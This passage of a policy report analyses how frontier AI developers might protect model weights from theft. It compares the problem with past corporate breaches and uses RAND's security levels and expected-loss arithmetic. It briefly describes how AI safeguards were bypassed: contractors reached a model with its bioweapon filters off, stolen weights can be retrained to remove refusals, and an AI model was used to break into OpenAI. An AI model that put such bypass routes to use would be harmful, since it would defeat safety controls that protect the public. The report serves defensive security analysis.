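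Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to start a race. He said this had "real commercial consequences". The company was small and had few customers to lose, but it may have given up the chance to be first.

Everyday friction from security measures can set research back as much as an announced delay. If two-person approvals and offline computers slow all research by 5%, the developer loses about 18 days of work a year, or six weeks in a little over two years. None of this lost time appears in a security budget. A developer could protect its weights much better by accepting slower work, with little change in its budget. It could also double the budget without slowing anyone down.

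However, delaying a training run for six weeks delays progress by less than six weeks, because research continues during the pause and the next model can start from better methods. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's pause sets back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the figure is slightly higher.

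Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model to improve later ones. The same forecasters expect that this rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if it stayed in force while AI took over more of the research. That is several times the delay they expect from the six-week pause.

The estimate of two to three days suggests that Anthropic gave up less than six weeks of its technical lead, so the sacrifice was probably smaller than it sounds. The commercial cost depends on when the finished model goes on sale, which could still be delayed by the full six weeks. Six weeks of work on protecting the weights could improve security even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

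### What outsiders can't see

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and about 94 of its roughly 300 pages list risks to the business. A filing like this is a poor guide to a security budget, as Capital One's accounts were. Anthropic's costs are about $60 billion a year, based on the adjusted operating margin of 11% that Mowshowitz gives. If its security budget were $600 million, doubling it would raise total costs by only 1%.

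Outsiders also can't see which security requests the finance chief turned down, how many people can access the model weights, or how often attackers have tried to steal them. Developers have good reason to keep some of this secret, because it would help a thief. Anthropic has begun to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. These evaluators could check whether protections work as described, but their reports would have to leave out some of the most important details.

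As a public company, Anthropic now falls under the SEC's rule on reporting material incidents, and the theft of a leading model's weights would surely qualify. But the Attorney General might delay the report if a foreign government committed the theft. Developers without public shareholders don't have to report under this rule.

No frontier developer appears to have confirmed that anyone has stolen its most capable model's weights. The closest known cases are leaks of weights that the developer had already given to someone else. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online, about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model.

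This record is much too short to be reassuring. Suppose three developers each face a 10% chance of theft every year. The chance that none of them suffers a theft in three years is 39%. If half of all thefts go undetected or unannounced, the chance of no confirmed theft in that time is 63%. A developer that waited for a confirmed theft before treating the danger as serious could therefore wait years, even if the yearly risk were already high.

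## Why learning from a loss fails when model weights are stolen

After a confirmed theft of its model weights, a frontier developer would probably respond as Target and Equifax did, with a bigger budget and new managers. That could protect its next model, but the thief would still have a working copy of the stolen one.

### What companies could undo after a breach

After Target's breach, banks could cancel the affected cards and issue new ones. The thieves still had the numbers, but a cancelled number is nearly useless. SolarWinds could replace the infected updates and revoke the digital certificate that had marked them as genuine, though the attackers kept the emails they had already copied.

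The people in Equifax's files had fewer options. The US government rarely replaces a Social Security number, and nobody can change a birth date. People can freeze their credit files, which makes it harder for a thief to borrow in their names, but the thief can wait until they lift the freeze.

| What the intruders took | What anyone could undo | What the intruders could keep using |
|---|---|---|
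| Card numbers (Target) | Banks could cancel and replace the cards | Names, addresses and phone numbers |
| Identity records (Equifax) | People could freeze their credit files | Birth dates and nearly all social security numbers |
| Card applications (Capital One) | Prosecutors believed they had recovered the data | Nothing, as far as anyone knows |
| Access through a trusted update (SolarWinds) | The company could revoke the certificate and replace the update | Emails and documents they had copied |
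| Model weights | The developer could close the way in | A working model |

A thief can use stolen weights without anyone else accepting them, whereas a bank can refuse a stolen card number and a customer's computer can reject a false update if it doesn't trust the certificate. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two things a thief would still need, which are computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations that the weights fit into). The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already "irreversibly leaked", citing LLaMA and Mistral.

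Like stolen model weights, the identity records stolen from Equifax can't be taken back, but the theft of a record mainly endangers the person it describes rather than the public.

### A theft that leaves the original in place

Copying weights doesn't change the original file, so the developer's model works as before. SecurityWeek points out that a skilled intruder could copy the weights, leave and misuse them without anyone knowing. Card theft is eventually discovered because fraudulent purchases appear on people's statements, but a spy agency that runs a stolen model on its own computers creates no such record. Posting the weights online reveals the theft, but a government has good reason to keep them to itself.

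Late discovery also helps much less when model weights are stolen. Banks can still cancel stolen cards if a retailer discovers the theft after two weeks, but a developer has to notice before the copying finishes. In the earlier example of a two-terabyte model, copying takes under six hours without a speed limit and 23 days with a strict one. The breached businesses in Trustwave's 2013 report took 210 days on average to detect an intrusion, so even with the strict limit, a developer would have to detect one about nine times as fast.

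The developer also loses control over how people use the model. Developers filter questions and answers, and watch for and close suspicious accounts, but they do this on their own servers, so a thief can run the weights without these safeguards. The stolen copy would still be trained to refuse some requests, but more training can weaken or remove those refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026) describes the same problem with open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights.

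A smaller incident at Anthropic shows how much this control is worth. In April 2026 an outsider told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get access to its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The flaw had been open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the tip because the contractors were using the model on Anthropic's servers and had not taken the weights. If they had taken the weights, closing the flaw would not have ended their access to the model.

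### Why the case for reacting breaks down

Barth and colleagues' argument for reacting to attacks holds only if the defender can survive each attack, notice it, and then move money quickly. A developer might well not notice the theft of its weights, and the other two conditions are also doubtful.

A frontier developer would probably survive the theft of its weights as a company, since it would still have its customers and its own copy of the model. But in Böhme and Moore's model, the firm loses only 2.5% of its asset in each attack, whereas a thief who copies the weights gets everything at once. Barth and colleagues' guarantee also concerns the attacker's average profit over many attacks. A defender who let the first attacker copy the weights and stopped the next 99 attacks would still have an excellent average.

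The lesson would still help developers protect later models. They release new ones every few months, and could apply it to each release if they can improve their defences quickly enough.

A developer can often strengthen its defenses against criminals within weeks. It can reduce the number of people with access, require two approvals or slow down outgoing data. It can also delete stray copies of the weights without waiting for a theft or constructing a new building. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who works on security standards for AI developers, said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops.

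Defences against governments take much longer. RAND's 2024 report defined five levels of protection by the attackers each should stop. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and company insiders, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hackers. Level 5 should stop most of the few top-priority operations by the most capable states. After interviewing about 30 experts, RAND's researchers concluded that level 5 was not yet possible and that some of the work could take years.

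Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first draft of the requirements for level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They plan for attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The weights would stay in sealed areas of a network with no outside connection. Each area would be in a single building, in windowless rooms shielded against radio signals, and nobody could enter alone. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop thieves from copying the weights even if every other protection failed.

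The draft starts with the slowest measures, such as buildings and hardware, because developers can't add them at short notice. Chips are a particular problem because their security features take years to develop, and a developer has to ask for them while the manufacturer is still designing the chip. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029.

If a secure building takes two years to construct and a developer trains a new leading model every six months, a developer that starts building after a theft will train about four more models before the building opens. Extra money can't shorten the construction time much. Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks, which may be long enough to tighten permissions but not to build a data centre.

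Anthropic's plans show how slow the work is. According to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, in May 2026 the company was sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built a prototype to find out how much an isolated network would slow its work, but had not focused on physical security to match. It aims to finish most of a separate list of security improvements by July 2027.

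Developers' security therefore still falls far short of what they need. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). But Anthropic had already said in its August risk report that its safeguards didn't cover state hackers who use chains of previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer's did.

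Even a perfectly secure building wouldn't protect every secret. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes a similar set of security levels for the methods behind a model, some of which a person could reveal in a short conversation. As with stolen weights, a developer can't take these methods back once they leak.

### What a month of waiting can cost

In the earlier consulting example, waiting a month before hiring was worth $160,000 more than hiring at once. The firm could absorb any breach in that month. The following extension, which is this report's own, adds a loss that the firm can't reverse. Let q be the extra probability of such a loss if the firm waits a month, and L its cost, and suppose that hiring the consultants at once would have prevented it. Waiting is then the worse choice if

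q × L > $160,000.

| Irrecoverable loss | Extra risk above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 0.16%, or 1 in 625 |
| $1 billion | 0.016%, or 1 in 6,250 |
| $10 billion | 0.0016%, or 1 in 62,500 |

Counting losses to others lowers the limit further. If a theft would cost the firm $10 billion and everyone else $90 billion, waiting is worse overall once the extra risk exceeds 0.00016%.

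The formula makes waiting look better than it is because it includes only one month of risk. In the original example, the firm turns the consultants down if it learns during the month that their savings would be low. If the consultants would also have reduced the risk of theft every month, the firm goes without that protection for the rest of the year. Hiring them at once gives 12 months of protection, while waiting gives 11 months half the time, or 5.5 on average. Waiting is therefore worse if 6.5 × q × L exceeds $160,000, which requires q × L to exceed only about $25,000.

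However, these percentages are tiny because they come from comparing a $1 million contract with a multibillion-dollar loss, and protection against a foreign government costs far more. If every amount in the consulting example is multiplied by 1,000, so that the decision concerns a $1 billion security programme, waiting a month is worth $160 million. With a $10 billion loss and the simpler formula, waiting remains the better choice unless it adds at least 1.6 percentage points to the risk. A risk of 1.6% a month is about 18% a year, and a developer could reasonably believe that its own risk is lower. If outsiders would lose another $90 billion, the limit falls to 0.16% a month, or about 2% a year. A company that several governments would like to steal from would find it much harder to show that its risk is below 2%.

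The risk may also be rising. According to *The AI Security Landscape*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, AI agents can now carry out complex cybersecurity tasks on their own. Developers can also use them for defence, but an estimate of q from a few years ago may still be too low.

Waiting also teaches the developer very little. Suppose a developer thinks its monthly risk of theft is either 0.1% or 2%, with equal probability. After a year without a theft, it should still give the higher figure a 44% chance. If it would notice only half of all thefts, that chance should be 47%. The $160,000 was the value of decisive information, which a year without a theft doesn't provide.

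A developer can learn other things by waiting, such as whether better equipment is coming. In 2024 RAND's experts strongly favoured confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, but the technology wasn't ready for large-scale use. Thiergart and colleagues say current chips still fall short. A developer that buys too early may have to replace its equipment.

That is a reason to delay some purchases but not the whole programme. Thiergart and colleagues suggest paying early for whatever takes longest, so that a developer could switch to level 5 within six months of deciding to. Suppose a secure building costs $300 million and takes two years, while the other measures cost $700 million and take six months. A developer that has already put up the building can hold off on spending the $700 million and still be ready six months after it decides to act, whereas one that has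 spent nothing needs two years. The developer still delays most of the spending, but it doesn't wait for a theft before starting the slowest work.

### How long a stolen model stays valuable

The strongest reason to worry less about theft is that models become outdated quickly. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a set of proposals for US policy, puts China's AI industry about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Chinese companies also release many of the best open-weight models. If anyone can soon download something just as good, a stolen model gives the thief an advantage only for months. RAND notes that there's no point in guarding copies of a model once its developer has made the weights public.

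Suppose criminals with a stolen model could do an extra $1 billion of damage in the first month, and this extra damage fell steadily to zero over eight months as free models caught up. The total would be about $4 billion. If free models caught up in four months, it would be about $2 billion. Faster catch-up would limit the harm, but it wouldn't undo the attacks that hospitals and banks had already suffered.

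The advantage may be smaller than developers suggest. Some researchers told Fortune (2026) that smaller, cheaper open models might already be able to do much of what Mythos could. But according to the Frontier Model Forum, Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting security flaws, so open models had not matched it on everything.

Comparisons between public models can also understate what a thief would gain. In August 2026 Anthropic had a stronger model that it had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A thief inside the company could steal that model instead of a public one.

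A government could also use a stolen model to improve its own AI. Any research the model does remains useful after the model is out of date. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for developers close to fully automating AI research. At that stage, much of a model's value would come from work inside the company, and a seven-month lead could matter more than it does now because each month of research would achieve more.

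Thieves also need computing power, which limits some more than others. Just holding the weights of a two-terabyte model would take at least ten advanced chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each. A lone criminal might struggle to get them, but a government or a large company wouldn't. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that models process. At that price, $10,000 buys about two billion tokens, or 1.5 billion words. That is plenty for a fraud campaign or a search for software flaws, but far too little to serve millions of customers.

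By contrast, RAND cites estimates of $78 million to nearly $200 million for the computing needed to train the leading models of that time. A thief avoids this cost. So a lack of chips limits how much thieves can do with a stolen model, but they need far fewer chips to use it than to train one.

These limits make a smaller L reasonable, especially for an ordinary model that competitors are about to match. They are a weak reason to lower L for an unreleased model that is well ahead of its competitors, which is also the kind a government would most like to steal.

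### Learning without a theft

A developer can learn much of what a theft would reveal by paying people to attempt one, which security specialists call red-teaming. RAND recommends outside reviews from level 2. At level 3, it recommends an elite outside team that can see the system's design and code and tests what a dishonest employee could do. At level 4, it recommends deliberate attempts to copy the weights out. The developer can survive these attacks, observe them and repeat them, so Barth and colleagues' argument for reacting applies much better to tests than to real thefts.

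A developer could put a harmless file of the same size next to the weights and ask a team to steal it. If the team succeeds, the developer learns how it got in, how long the copying took and whether anybody noticed. The developer might learn less from a real theft, because a careful thief would erase the evidence.

When testers fail to break in, the result shows much less than a success would, because the developer may be safe only from attackers like its testers. A team of 20 with a few weeks can't imitate 1,000 people with several years. Governments also collect software flaws that nobody else knows about, and RAND cites an earlier study in which outsiders typically took five years to discover the same flaw.

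AI could make the tests cheaper and more frequent. Anthropic says its automated system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, and took one or two days where people had taken weeks or months. But these tests tried to get past filters on biological weapons, not to steal weights. Attackers can use AI as well. Researchers from a small Indian firm used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). OpenAI was fortunate that the researchers made their route public.

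Tests also help only if the board makes managers act on the results, and Capital One's board sometimes failed to make them act on auditors' concerns.

Developers can also learn from one another's incidents, like the firm in the consulting example that joined an industry group. The few frontier developers use similar chips and software, so a weakness at one may well exist at the others. They have no confirmed theft of a leading model to study, so they would have to share reports of failed attacks and near misses, such as the contractors' access to Mythos Preview. Companies have good reason to keep these quiet, as OpenAI did for a year after its 2023 intrusion.

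A legal duty to report would help with that. Anthropic's proposed *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) counts unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident". But a rule that covers only successful thefts would still come too late for the first victim, and would miss thefts nobody notices. The US government could partly make up for this by telling developers what its intelligence agencies know about planned attacks. IAPS proposes that the National Security Agency extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers and their data centres to help them detect threats.

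Insurance looks less promising. An insurer that covered several developers could inspect them all and charge the careless ones more, which would give them a reason to improve before a theft. But it would have almost no past losses to base its prices on, and a flaw in a widely used chip could lead to thefts from several of the insurer's customers at once. The thief would also still have the model, even if the insurer covered the full loss.

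Minimum security requirements don't depend on anyone having suffered a loss, and they bind careless developers as well as careful ones. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says that developers "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (quoted by Mehta from the Financial Times). In Europe, developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, which the research organisation METR notes has to go beyond best practice. That promise gets stricter as the field improves, but it's hard to check. If every developer is at level 3, the industry's best practice may still not keep out a foreign government.

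A minimum level of spending would be easier to check, but the money could go to the wrong things, as it may have under the post-breach settlements. A required level of protection would serve the purpose more directly, if inspectors could test it, but the level is hard to choose. Some of RAND's experts thought level 3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a developer could limit outgoing data without severely disrupting its own work.

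A government could start with requirements that don't depend on settling this, such as keeping weights off laptops and paying outsiders to try to steal them. Level 5 would need more help from the state. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet their staff well enough without the government. Developers couldn't comply with a law that required level 5 immediately, but a law could require them to begin the buildings and chip designs now. This would be expensive, and some of the money would be wasted, but developers could reach level 5 years sooner than if they began after a theft.
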